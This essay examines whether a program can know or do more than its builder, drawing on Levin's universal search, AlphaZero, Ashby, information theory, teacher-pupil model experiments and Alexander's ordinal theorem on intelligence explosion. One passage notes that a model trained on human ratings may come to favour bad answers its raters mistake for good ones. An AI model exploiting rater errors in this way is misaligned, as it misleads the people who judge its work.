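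Recent results have both weakened and strengthened that belief. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which implies that P and NP differ. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem that asks whether some way of setting *n* variables to true or false makes a formula of a certain kind true. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a method from 1985 that takes about 1.618ⁿ, which is still exponential. The hypothesis was that every method must take exponential time, but the new methods take less, although still more than polynomial time. In November, the companies proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the claim that P and NP differ. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) said that his confidence that P and NP differ had dropped from 97 to 95 percent after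 the first result and risen to 96 after the second. A day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he said he felt for the first time that a proof that they differ was not far off. In December, a post on Computational Complexity advised readers not to expect one soon.

Less is known about how hard factoring is. It is in NP, but few researchers expect it to be NP-complete, so ordinary computers might be able to factor quickly even if P and NP differ. In November 2026 an AI system at Google proved, without unproven assumptions, that a known method factors an *n*-digit number in roughly 2^(∛n) steps. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) quotes an industry expert who says the proof confirms the existing method's speed and doesn't provide a faster method. No one has proved that a much faster method is impossible.

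People can use generate and test without knowing whether P equals NP, because the test is equally easy to write either way. If P equals NP and the proof gives a practical method, finding an answer will be nearly as easy as checking one, and builders will be able to get answers to almost anything they can test. If P and NP differ, some searches will stay slow however clever the builder is.

### Levin's search

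The candidates can also be programs that look for answers, in which case the builder doesn't even need to know a method. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin announced in 1973 that a single algorithm solves every search problem with checkable answers, in a time that is optimal up to a constant factor and a small added term. *levins great discoveries* (2011) notes that he didn't say how. Levin has since explained that he adapted a construction from Andrei Kolmogorov's work on information, which used Turing's universal machine.

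The algorithm needs a programming language in which every program is a string of 0s and 1s and no program is the beginning of a longer one. Given a test for the answer, it goes like this:

1. In stage *k*, take every program that is at most *k* bits long.
2. Run each of them for 2^(k−ℓ) steps, where ℓ is the program's length. A program one bit shorter gets twice as long.
3. Whenever a program prints something, test it. If it passes, print it and stop.
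4. If nothing passes, go on to stage *k* + 1, where every program gets twice as many steps as before.

The programs have to take turns because some of them never stop. *the best algorithm ever* (2023) points out that if a search ran each program to the end before starting the next, it could get stuck on an early one and never reach the right one.

Suppose the fastest factoring program were only 10 bits long and needed 1,000 steps to factor some number and test the answer. In stage 20 it gets 1,024 steps, which is enough. Stage *k* takes at most 2ᵏ steps in total, so the first 20 stages take at most about 2.1 million steps, or 2,100 times as many as the program needs alone. If a longer number takes the program a million steps, it finishes in stage 30, after at most about 2.1 billion steps, which is again about 2,100 times as many. This multiple depends on the length of the program, not on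 the size of the problem, and is at most 4 × 2^ℓ for a program of ℓ bits.

Computational Complexity's *Universal Search* (2003) can therefore offer its readers, in a whisper, an algorithm within a constant factor of the best possible one for factoring, although nobody knows what the best one is. There is a stranger consequence too. If P equals NP, then Levin's search already finds the answer to every NP problem that has one in polynomial time, and people have had the algorithm for half a century without knowing that it was fast. (When there is no answer, it runs for ever.)

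Nobody uses it, because the constant factor is enormous. A 50-bit program is about six typed characters long, and 2⁵⁰ is about 10¹⁵, so the search would take tens of millions of years to do a job that takes the program one second. If the ten-line factoring program has 200 characters, or 1,600 bits, the factor is about 10⁴⁸¹. Marcus Hutter found a version that is only about five times slower than the best method, but it has a very large fixed delay at the start. The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis has a similar weakness. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables or clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

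Levin's search still helps us work out what a builder must know. To write it for factoring, they must know what a factor is and how to run a program, but they don't need to know the factors or any method of finding them. Anything else they know about the subject saves time, and the ten lines cut the running time by a factor of about 10⁴⁸¹.

That favours the delegation argument more than it may seem to, because in practice most of the work goes into finding good candidates, and the builder often supplies them. Yudkowsky points out that if engineers test four promising designs and keep the best, the testing has contributed at most 2 bits of information, and the rest came from whoever thought of the designs. Smith (2006), in *Mathematical definition of “intelligence” (abbreviated version)*, proves a similar result for a whole mind. A short program can eventually match any rival on every test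 with quickly checkable answers, by trying out possible rivals and copying whichever has scored best so far. But the time this takes grows exponentially with the length of the rival's program. Smith also argues, from standard conjectures, that no method can avoid this in the worst case. So a program needs good guesses about where to look if it is to be useful within a human lifetime.

### Learning where to look

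A program can learn which guesses are promising from the results of its own attempts, so the builder doesn't have to supply them. In reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, each attempt gets a score, and the program's weights change so that choices that led to high scores become more likely. The builder writes the scoring rule and the method for adjusting the weights.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, learned in this way from self-play. Its builders gave it the rules of each game, but no human games or advice about strategy. Its neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and a value between −1 and 1 that predicts the result for the player whose turn it is. The network's weights start out random, so at first both outputs are useless. Training then repeats the same cycle.

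1. **Search.** From the current position, the program explores possible continuations 800 times. Each time it follows moves that have a high probability, or that have turned out well so far, until it reaches a position it hasn't examined. The network gives that position a value, and the program uses it to update its estimate of every move that led there.
2. **Play.** The program makes a move, usually one that the search tried often. Then it does the same for the other side.
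3. **Score.** When the game ends, the rules determine the result: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. **Adjust.** For every position in the game, the training algorithm changes the weights to reduce the error

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

Here *z* is the result of the game and *v* is the value that the network predicted. For each move *a*, π(a) is the share of the 800 tries that the search spent on it, and p(a) is the probability that the network gave it. (The full formula also has a small penalty for large weights.)

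Suppose the network gives a knight move a probability of 10 percent and the position a value of 0.1. The search finds that the move leads to good positions and uses 500 of its 800 tries on it, and the player who made the move wins the game. Training will then push the probability from 10 percent towards 62.5 percent, and the value from 0.1 towards 1. In a similar position later, the search will start with the knight move and can use its tries to look further ahead.

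The cycle works because looking ahead improves on the network's initial evaluation of a position, and training then gets the network to produce the improved evaluation without looking ahead. The results of finished games keep these evaluations from drifting away from what actually wins. Near the end of a game, the search can reach checkmate, so it doesn't have to rely on the network there. As the evaluations of these late positions become accurate, they help the program evaluate the positions that lead to them.

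Samuel had to list the factors that his checkers program weighed, but AlphaZero's builders listed none. They designed the network, set the number of tries and wrote the formula for the error, but they didn't need an opinion about whether a knight is better than a bishop. They had to know only the rules of chess, including which positions count as won. They didn't put their own judgment of chess positions into the program, though someone might still doubt that it can get anything out of playing itself that its builders hadn't put in.

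### Problems without a test

Games suit this method because the rules determine who won. Smith restricts his definition of intelligence to questions whose answers a program can check in polynomial time, since otherwise nobody could justify a score to a sceptic, or perhaps even calculate it. He thinks this still covers much of what mathematicians, physicists and programmers do, such as finding a proof shorter than 200 pages.

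However, a test for the final answer may not be enough if it gives no guidance along the way. In November 2026 the company Brilliant set a group of AI agents to work on P versus NP in public, and accepted only claims that passed the proof checker Lean. Maier (2026) reports in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* that after about twenty hours the agents had 457 checked lemmas (small results that might serve as steps in a larger proof). Maier sees no sign in these figures that the problem is closer to an answer. Lean can confirm that a lemma is true but not that it will be useful.

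For other questions there isn't even a final test. No program can check which school curriculum will serve children best over the next fifty years, or whether a novel is any good, so generate and test doesn't apply as it stands. Builders can substitute something they can measure, as the owner of Wiener's bottle factory did, but it may not be what they want. They can also ask people to rate the answers and train the program on the ratings. The program may then learn to write answers the raters like better than anything they could write themselves. But the standard is now the raters' judgment, so if they tend to mistake a certain kind of bad answer for a good one, the search will favour answers of that kind.

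## Can more come out of a program than its builder put in?

In March 1952 Ashby spoke in New York at one of the Macy conferences, a series of scientific meetings that had helped to establish cybernetics. He asked whether a mechanical chess player can outplay its designer, and he thought it could. His machine would vary its play at random, keep the variations that did well in actual games and drop the others. The designer would not have to know which variations were good, so the machine could end up playing in a way the designer had never thought of.

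Two engineers, Julian Bigelow and Jerome Wiesner, objected that randomness adds no information, and that trying variations at random does no better than going through them systematically. Their objection fits a version of the delegation argument which holds that a machine has only the ability its builder put into it.

Bigelow and Wiesner were right about randomness. Random digits have nothing to do with chess, and a machine that worked through the same variations in order would find the same good ones. But Ashby's machine also learns which games it wins. Suppose it has 2²⁰ (about a million) ways of playing, and one of them is best. Identifying the best one takes 20 bits of information. A game that ends in a win or a loss supplies at most one bit, so the machine needs at least 20 games, and in practice many more. Those bits come from the games, not from the designer or the random digits. Ashby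 published a paper on the question in the same year. The editors' introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of Ashby's collected papers, summarizes the paper's conclusion that the true designer of such a machine is its human designer together with the environment that sends it information.

AlphaZero became far better at chess than its builders by playing only against itself, using rules they had typed in. It is harder to say where the information comes from in this case, because none seems to enter from outside.

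### Ashby's intelligence amplifier

In 1956 Ashby proposed a machine for solving social and economic problems that are beyond the human intellect. He expected a critic to object that the machine could do no more than its designer, because it "can select only what he has made it to select".

Ashby compared this critic to a medieval engineer who knows about levers and pulleys. The engineer might have said that no machine worked by a man can put out more work than the man puts in, so no machine can amplify his power. Yet a stoker who shovels coal into a furnace can keep a whole factory running without violating conservation of energy, because burning the coal releases much more energy than lifting it takes.

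Ashby wanted to do the same with selection, which he considered the core of intelligence. He argued that producing ideas is easy. If the collisions of molecules in a cubic centimetre of air are read in a suitable code, they spell out the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 more than a hundred thousand times a second. They spell out false variants just as readily, which a mathematician has learned to leave out.

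In one of his examples, Ashby needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a one-bit selection. That choice leads his secretary to pick Green's number out of the 50,000 in the telephone directory, which is a selection of 15.6 bits.

But the secretary can't do this without the directory, which somebody had to compile, just as the stoker can't work without coal. An intelligence amplifier also needs a supply of something its designer lacks. In Ashby's design, this comes from random variation and the world's response to it.

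Ashby had already built a small machine on this principle, the Homeostat. It had four connected boxes of electrical components, each with a needle. When the needles strayed from the centre, the machine switched to another of about 300,000 settings from a table of random numbers, and it kept switching until the needles were steady. It found settings that worked without Ashby knowing in advance which ones would, though steadying four needles is not beyond human ability.

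The main difficulty with this kind of generate and test is time. A plan with a thousand components and a hundred options for each has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, and testing them all at one a second would take more than 10¹⁹⁹² years. If the machine could settle each component separately, it would need only 100,000 tests, or a little over a day. Ashby thought that social and economic problems often break into parts like this, but he admitted that nobody had explored the question adequately.

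### Two theorems about information

Mathematicians have proved precise versions of the idea that nothing comes out which has not gone in. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of symbols x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x and stops. A million 7s in a row have a low complexity, because a very short program prints them. A million random digits almost certainly have no description much shorter than the digits themselves. If a program f turns an input x into an output f(x), then

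K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where c is a constant that depends only on the programming language. The proof is short. Join the shortest program that prints x to the shortest version of f, and the result prints f(x). The output therefore never needs a description much longer than those two together.

AlphaZero's weights take up megabytes, but by this measure they contain very little information, because a short program with the rules of chess, the training algorithm and a starting value for its random-number generator could reproduce them all.

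This doesn't limit which problems a program can solve, because the answers to hard problems are often short. The two prime factors of the 30-digit number take about 100 bits to write down, far fewer than the 1,600 bits of the ten-line program that finds them. The answer to a yes-or-no question takes one bit. K also doesn't measure running time. "The two prime factors of this number" is a complete description of the factors, and the builder had that description before the program ran, but didn't have the factors themselves, which took 500 trillion divisions to find.

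The other theorem, the *data processing inequality*, is about what a program can know of the outside world. The mutual information I(X; W) is the number of bits by which learning X reduces uncertainty about W, on average. If someone works out Y from X alone, with no other source of information about W, then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

For example, if a witness who is right nine times out of ten reports which side of a hidden fair coin is up, the report carries about 0.53 bits of information about the coin. No analysis of the report can extract more. A second, independent and equally reliable witness raises the total to about 0.74 bits, but only because the second report adds new data.

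To apply this to a builder, let X be everything the builder put into the program, Y the program's output and W some fact about the world. If the program receives nothing else, its output can't carry more information about W than the builder supplied. For example, a program with no outside input can't determine how much rain fell last night. But the limit no longer applies when the program reads a rain gauge, because Y then doesn't depend on X alone. The program can report last night's rainfall even if the builder finished work years earlier and doesn't know it.

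Under Shannon's theory, learning a number's prime factors conveys zero bits to anyone who already has the number, because the number determines its factors. The theory treats people as though they already knew all the consequences of what they know, an assumption Turing warned about in 1950.

### When computing time is limited

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trace such results to the fact that both theories assume an observer with unlimited computing power. They propose a measure for observers with a time limit. Among the programs that can predict some data X within the limit, they choose the program P that minimises

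|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of further bits needed to specify the data, given the program's predictions. Finzi and colleagues call the first term *epiplexity*, meaning the structure that this observer can learn from the data. The second term is the part that still looks random to the observer.

They tested the idea on cellular automata. Each is a row of cells containing 0 or 1, and at every step a fixed rule gives each cell a new value based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 such rules, so eight bits are enough to identify one. The team ran three of the rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the last row from the first.

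| Rule | How the models did | Structure learned | Apparent randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | They soon predicted it perfectly | Little | Little |
| 30 | They made no progress | Almost none | As much as possible |
| 54 | They kept improving with more computing | A lot | A moderate amount |

An observer with unlimited time could predict all three perfectly from the eight-bit rule, but for the models, running rule 54 had created something to learn.

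In another experiment with rule 54, models without enough computing power to work through every step appear to have learned shortcuts, such as recognising shapes that travel along the row and predicting what happens when they collide. Nobody had written these shapes into the rule. Above a certain amount of computing, a model that worked through the intermediate steps did better, and the measured epiplexity suddenly fell, probably because the model had learned the simple rule itself.

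This partly supports the defender, because the knowledge of shapes and collisions substituted for time, and an observer with enough time didn't need it. But builders don't have unlimited time either, so a program can give them knowledge they can use and don't have. As Finzi and colleagues point out, epiplexity measures how much of that knowledge there is, not how useful it is.

They also show that a learner may need skills that the source of its data never used. A crime writer can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the murderer's name has to work it out from the clues. To imitate this, the team generated sequences of symbols from a table of probabilities and hid part of the table from the models. The models learned to estimate the hidden probabilities from the sequence so far, although the program that generated the data did no estimating.

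### Learners that pass their teachers

The same thing can happen when the data come from people. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on records of chess games from the website Lichess. The records gave the moves and results as text, without the rules. One model's training data included only games by players rated 1,000 or lower, and two others had limits of 1,300 and 1,500. The researchers rated each model by having it play 300 games against a chess engine.

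The models that learned from players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of around 1,500. This put the first model about 500 points above the best player it had learned from, a lead with which a player usually scores about 95 percent of the available points. The model that learned from players rated up to 1,500 did not outperform the best of them.

Zhang and colleagues explain this as a majority vote. Say three players face the same three positions, and each blunders in a different one. Each player finds two good moves out of three, but the majority's move is good in all three positions. A model that plays each move as often as the players do also copies their blunders, and the authors prove that, under their assumptions, it can't beat the best player. Their models beat the best of the players they imitated only when set to choose the most probable move almost every time.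 Voting fails if everyone makes the same mistake. The higher-rated players' moves varied less, which may be why the third model gained nothing. The authors add that removing errors in this way is no evidence that a model can find solutions that no human expert could.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, looked for other ways a model could outperform its teachers. They invented fictional people and places, simulated experts who each knew some of the facts about them, and trained language models on what the experts wrote.

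- With 100 experts who were each right about only 20 percent of the facts, the model answered over 80 percent of questions correctly. The experts' mistakes were scattered, so the right answer was usually still the most common one.
- When each expert knew 1 or 10 percent of the facts and wrote mostly about those, the model came close to perfect accuracy with enough experts. It had learned from whoever knew the subject.
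- Some questions required two facts that no single expert knew together, such as who someone's employer is and where that employer was born. The model got 34 percent of these right, against 20 percent for a simple guessing strategy, and over 60 percent when it could write out the intermediate step.

Only the last result goes beyond what someone had already written down, and even there the experts had supplied both facts. Abreu and colleagues say their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

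Someone who believes that no more can come out of a program than its builder put in can count everyone who contributed to the training data as the builder. Maguire, Moser and Maguire (2020), in *Are people smarter than machines?*, make a similar argument for all of humanity. They accept that machines can beat any individual, but see a machine as a store of human effort that people reuse, and argue that machines "never provide information to humanity as a whole". For example, AlphaGo defeated a top Go professional, then lost 100 games to 0 to a newer program, AlphaGo Zero. Because people built AlphaGo Zero, Maguire and colleagues infer that humanity must know something about Go that AlphaGo doesn't.

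That inference doesn't hold. AlphaGo learned partly from human games, while AlphaGo Zero learned only from self-play. AlphaGo Zero's builders knew more about how to make a program learn, but they put less knowledge of Go into it, and no person chose the weights that gave it its extra skill. A defender of the inference could still call those weights stored human effort, since people built the machine that produced them. But then anything a machine does is human effort by definition, and no discovery could count against the claim. Maguire and colleagues themselves dismiss claims of humanity's ultimate superiority as useless intuitions.

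In some more recent experiments, the teacher is another program. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a chain of language models trained on strategy games. Each learned from the weaker model before it, using only the answers that a separate filter marked as trustworthy. The chain ran from a model with 0.6 billion weights to one with 14 billion. The last model did better than the same model trained directly by the weakest teacher, and better than one trained on an equal number of correct answers. However, the pupils were larger than their teachers and, like Turing's pupil, already had abilities of their own.

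*SWE-growth* (2026) describes a similar result for repairing software. The teacher solved 192 of 688 tasks, and before training the student solved 195. After training with the teacher's guidance, the student solved 208, including 25 that neither had solved before. The gain is small, and some of the 25 may be luck, because a model that tries the same task twice doesn't always get the same result.

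A model that is worse at solving tasks can be better at teaching them, which suggests that teaching does more than transfer the teacher's ability. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) describes a test in which student models learned from several models' successful attempts at the same set of computer tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best of the teachers at solving tasks, but its attempts were the least useful to imitate. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the worst at solving tasks and produced the best students.

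### Learning from one's own output

A model can also write its own training material. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) argues that this alone can't produce open-ended improvement. If the only goal of training is to reproduce what the previous model writes, perfect training gives an exact copy, and errors in training change the model without steering it toward improvement.

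Training a model on an earlier model's texts can easily make the new model worse. If the earlier model uses a rare idea in one text out of 100, a sample of 100 of its texts has a 37 percent chance of not containing the idea. A successor that learned only from a sample without the idea would never use it, and neither would any later model in the line. Researchers call this kind of loss model collapse.

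Zenil and colleagues conclude that a system needs some check that isn't just agreement with its own output. They call their thesis "narrower than a universal impossibility theorem" and correct the stronger claim that every generation needs at least some fixed share of outside correction. If the first correction removes 1/2 of a model's error, the next 1/3 of what is left, then 1/4 and so on, the corrections shrink towards zero, but so does the remaining error. If they shrink faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, about half of the original error is never removed.

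Proof checkers, experiments and measured performance all count as outside checks in their sense. AlphaZero has one too, because the rules of chess decide who won, whatever the network predicted. This is the best explanation of where its skill came from. The builder supplied the rules, and a very large amount of computing used them to work out which positions tend to win. Nobody had that knowledge beforehand, although it followed from the rules.

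In one method from Yang's thesis on self-improving AI, a model writes new texts based on a fixed collection of documents and then trains on both. Yang accepts that the new texts add no information to the collection. But they spell out implicit connections between documents, which helps a model that would not have found those connections by itself.

Yang credits the thesis's gains to quantity, not quality, but in one experiment part of the gain came from using earlier results well. A language model proposing ways to speed up training found better ones when it could see how its earlier ideas had performed than when it made the same number of proposals independently.

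To suggest that a creation might do more than outwork its creator, Yang turns to Albert Einstein's equations of general relativity, published in 1915. For a universe in which space is flat, they imply that

H² = 8πGρ / 3

where H is the rate at which the universe expands, G is the gravitational constant and ρ is the density of matter. If the universe contains any matter, the right-hand side is greater than zero, so H can't be zero and the universe must be expanding or contracting. The same is true for curved space, in that a universe with matter in it can't stay still. Einstein, like most astronomers of the time, believed that it did stay still, so in 1917 he added a term to the equations to allow this. In 1929 Edwin Hubble reported that distant galaxies are moving away from us, and that the farthest are moving fastest.

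Yang calls the story an analogy, not a proof. It is a good counterexample to the idea that a creator must know everything that follows from a creation. It is less convincing as a case of a creation outthinking its creator, because people had to derive the expansion from the equations, and Einstein was able to do so. He saw that his equations ruled out a static universe, and he changed them. Unlike equations on paper, a program can work out consequences without a person doing it.

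### Evolution and the threshold idea

Natural selection has produced minds. The Technium's essay on "up-creation" calls it a very dumb process whose only test is whether an organism dies. Unless some greater intelligence is behind evolution, as the essay notes some people believe, this means that intelligence can come from something that has none. Ashby noticed in 1956 that his amplifier selects solutions in the same way that Darwinian selection produces adaptations.

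A defender of the delegation argument can accept this. Evolution didn't write a list of instructions that it could follow by hand, so step 3 doesn't apply to it. It also had about four billion years, and in every generation the environment supplied new information about which organisms could survive. Evolution is therefore a counterexample to the idea that makers transfer their own ability to what they make, but not to the claim that a person could carry out a program's steps.

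Perhaps a mind has to be above a certain level to deliberately create a greater one. In his Technium essay, Kevin Kelly is confident that a frog is below this threshold and thinks a chimpanzee probably is too. He writes that people assume they are above it but have no proof, and that being able to imagine a greater mind doesn't mean being able to make one. At the time, he considered the evidence bleak and saw Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov as the one hopeful sign.

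In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) examines a related threshold, above which a mind could keep improving itself without limit. Sceptics called the belief in such machines the "bootstrap fallacy" because every program meant to keep improving itself had stalled, including the famous AM and Eurisko, which did well at first. Hall also gives an argument for the sceptics' side, that chimpanzees learn a great deal but will never build even a chimp-level AI, however long they work on it.

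Hall counters that evolution is also a search that builds on its own results, and by the sceptics' reasoning it should have stalled at single-celled life. Since it didn't, it must have some way of keeping the search manageable as organisms become more complex, and people might find one for software. The mathematician John von Neumann had explored a similar idea in his work on machines that copy themselves. He thought that machines below a certain level of complexity could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build machines at least as complex as themselves.

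If there is a threshold, the delegation argument fails for any maker above it. For single skills, people clearly are above it, since Samuel's program beat Samuel at checkers and AlphaZero's builders had no realistic chance of beating AlphaZero at chess. Whether people can build a mind that exceeds theirs in general is a separate question. The chimpanzee example doesn't settle it, because the delegation argument assumes that builders can follow a written program, and chimpanzees can't.

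Hall thinks that an average person may fall just short of the threshold, but that the scientific community doesn't. Individual scientists forget things, get stuck and die, while science as a whole keeps replacing its basic ideas and has no obvious limit on what it can learn. If people can build one machine with human-level intelligence, Hall argues, they can build many and have them work together as scientists do. The group could then solve problems that its builder couldn't solve in a lifetime, even if no single machine were smarter than the builder.

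## Is there a theorem that a designer must know more than its design?

Hall and the sceptics he answered argued by analogy with evolution, scientists and chimpanzees. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) gives a proof about machines that state mathematical facts. If one machine knows another's code and knows that everything the other asserts is true, the first ranks higher on a scale of intelligence that Alexander defines. Designers usually know the code of what they design, so Alexander suspects that a machine can't design one more intelligent than itself.

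This is the closest proven result to the delegation argument's conclusion, but its reasoning depends on what the designer knows about the design, not on whether the designer could carry out its steps.

### Counting past infinity

Alexander imagines each machine, which he calls an agent, alone in "an empty room totally devoid of stimulus and rewards", listing theorems forever. An agent "knows" a statement if the statement is true and appears on its list. He compares two agents by how far each can count.

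*Ordinals* are numbers that continue the count 0, 1, 2, ... past infinity. The first ordinal after all the whole numbers is ω (omega). Then come ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, and after all of those comes ω·2. Much later comes ε₀ (epsilon-zero), the first ordinal after all of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Counting down from any ordinal always ends after finitely many steps. From ω, for example, the first step down has to land on some whole number, perhaps a trillion, and from there at most a trillion steps remain.

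Alexander represents ordinals by programs that print other programs.

- A program that stops without printing anything stands for 0.
- A program that prints the program for 0 and stops stands for 1, and one that prints the program for 1 stands for 2.
- A program that runs for ever, printing the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on, stands for ω.

In general, a program stands for the smallest ordinal above those of all the programs it prints. An ordinal is *computable* if some program stands for it, and a program is *valid* if it stands for an ordinal. A program that prints its own text is not valid, because its ordinal would have to be larger than itself. Recognising a valid program can be hard, because validity may depend on everything the program will ever print.

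An agent's level is the smallest ordinal larger than every ordinal for which it knows a valid program. If an agent knows that the programs for 0, 1 and 2 are valid, and knows of no others, its level is 3. If it knows a valid program for every whole number but for no larger ordinal, its level is ω.

The scale is less arbitrary than it looks. To get from 1, 2, 3 to ω, someone has to notice a pattern and find a way to jump past all of it, and Alexander conjectures that each new kind of jump takes more intelligence than the one before. Logicians rank systems of axioms in a similar way. Alexander also compares the scale to an IQ test, which puts people in a single order even though intelligence probably doesn't have one.

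### The theorem and its proof

Agent A *totally endorses* agent B if A knows B's code and knows that everything B asserts is true. Alexander's Theorem 1 is that A's level is then strictly higher than B's, provided the agents also know one rule about ordinals, that a program which prints only valid programs is itself valid.

1. A knows B's code, so A knows of a program, Q, that prints exactly the programs B knows to be valid.
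2. A knows that B asserts only truths, so A knows that everything Q prints is valid.
3. By the rule about ordinals, A knows that Q is valid too.
4. Q stands for the smallest ordinal above all those that B knows a program for. That ordinal is B's level.
5. A's level is above every ordinal that A knows a program for, including Q's. So A's level is higher than B's.

If B knows programs for the whole numbers and nothing else, then Q stands for ω, and A's level is at least ω + 1.

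When children compete to name the biggest number, the second player can win by saying "yours plus one". A beats B in much the same way, by referring to B's answer. This works only if A knows that B's answer is a genuine ordinal, so A must know that B is truthful.

So no agent can totally endorse itself, because it would need a level higher than its own. The logician William Reinhardt had already proved this in a different way. *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (2011) presents the result as a choice. A machine that knows only truths and has some basic logic and arithmetic can know that it is truthful or know its own code, but not both.

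It also follows that there is no endless chain of agents in which each totally endorses the next, because their levels would have to decrease forever, which ordinals can't do. Alexander points out that this corollary doesn't involve intelligence, so it should interest people who reject his scale.

He then applies both results to I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. Suppose one system designs another. The designer presumably knows the design's code, and if it wants the design to be intelligent, it will make one that believes no mathematical falsehoods. It then totally endorses the design, so the design ranks lower than the designer. On these assumptions the explosion fails at the first step. Even a reader who doubts the scale has to accept that such a chain of designs can't continue for ever.

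Alexander answers the objection that the new system might learn things after its designer has finished. He replies that at any given moment the system will have made only finitely many observations, which someone can tell the designer. He first says that an intelligence explosion is "not a foregone conclusion", but later goes further and says that his results seem to disprove the possibility of one, or at least severely limit it.

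Alexander also allows an exception when two designers each write part of a machine's code and keep that part secret from the other. Neither would know the whole code, so neither would totally endorse the machine, and it might outrank them both. He compares this to the Knight–Darwin law in biology, which rules out an infinite line of organisms that each reproduce asexually.

The exception raises a doubt about what the levels measure. Suppose the two designers later show each other their code, and both know that the machine asserts only truths. By the theorem, each of them now outranks the machine. They rank higher because they can now rely on everything it knows, like a builder who counts a laptop's search as part of their own thinking. The machine hasn't changed, and neither designer has become better at designing.

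### An eternity to think

Alexander's agents know every logical consequence of what they know, so an agent that knows the axioms of arithmetic also knows the prime factors of every number. This assumes unlimited time, as with the immortal clerk, and Alexander acknowledges this by describing his agents as living in "a timeless space at infinity". To connect them with real systems, he imagines ordering some machines to do nothing but utter facts, and then cutting off all their senses. He admits that a few might assert that 1 = 0 out of spite, and that he can say little about those.

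Because of this idealisation, the theorem can hold even when the machine is far more useful than its designer. Suppose a builder trains a model to write proofs and connects it to the proof checker Lean, so that the combined program outputs only theorems Lean has checked. The builder has the program's code and, if they know that Lean's logic is sound, also knows that the program asserts only truths. The theorem's premises about the design are then true, so an idealised builder with unlimited time to make deductions ranks above the program. But the model might still prove in an afternoon a theorem that the actual builder would not have proved in a lifetime.

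### A program its builder cannot vouch for

The premise that the designer knows the design to be truthful can fail even when time is unlimited. An example from logic shows how.

Peano arithmetic is the standard list of axioms for the whole numbers. Set theory has a stronger list, from which mathematicians can derive nearly all of modern mathematics. Gödel noted in *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems* (1931) that people can carry out proofs in either system "according to a few mechanical rules". So a short program can go through every string of symbols in order of length, check whether each is a valid proof in set theory, and print the last line of each one that is. The programmer has to know the axioms and what counts as a valid step, but doesn't have to believe the axioms.

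Suppose the builder accepts only what follows from Peano arithmetic. The program eventually prints the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent, meaning that nobody can derive a contradiction from it. Set theory proves this by describing the set of all whole numbers and showing that every Peano axiom is true of it. The builder can never prove it because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system that contains basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list proves its own consistency.

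The program also ranks higher than its builder on Alexander's scale, provided that what set theory implies about ordinals is true. Peano arithmetic can prove that counting down from any ordinal below ε₀ must end, but it cannot prove this for ε₀ itself. Set theory can prove it for ε₀ and for vastly larger ordinals.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the builder doesn't totally endorse the program. They know every line of the code but can't prove that what it prints is true. Such a proof would also show that set theory is consistent, which can't be proved within set theory itself.

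A defender of the delegation argument can correctly say that the builder could run the program by hand and write down the same sentence. The builder could therefore still solve the problem by rote. But the same builder could also write a program that lists everything that follows from Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is *in*consistent. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, this system is consistent too, by the same theorem of Gödel's. Its program prints the opposite answer. Someone who ran both programs by hand would have two contradictory answers and no way to prove from Peano arithmetic which was right.

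The defender can then say that a builder who chose set theory was only lucky, like the typist who produces a proof by chance. This objection has some merit if the builder chose blindly, but people can have good reasons that fall short of a proof. Mathematicians have worked with set theory for about a century without finding a contradiction in it. That record is enough for most of them to rely on it, but not for total endorsement, which requires the builder to *know* that the program is truthful. Supposing that the builder accepts set theory from the start doesn't help the defender, because the builder can then write a program for a stronger system whose consistency set theory can't prove.

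The builders of trained models are even further from total endorsement. They have the code, because they have the weights, but they have no proof that the model asserts only truths. They would be wrong to believe it does, because language models sometimes assert falsehoods. Alexander wrongly infers that a designer who wants a design to be truthful must know that it is. Training can make a model more accurate without giving anyone that knowledge.

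The theorem does limit a designer who refuses to build anything without first proving that it will assert only truths. Everything this designer builds will rank below the designer on Alexander's scale.

### Gödel on creators and machines

In a footnote, Alexander says that Gödel anticipated his argument, and quotes Gödel's remark that "the creator necessarily knows all the properties of his creatures". Gödel explained that creatures can have only the properties their creator has given them. The remark comes from the Gibbs Lecture, which Gödel gave at Brown University in 1951, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel*.

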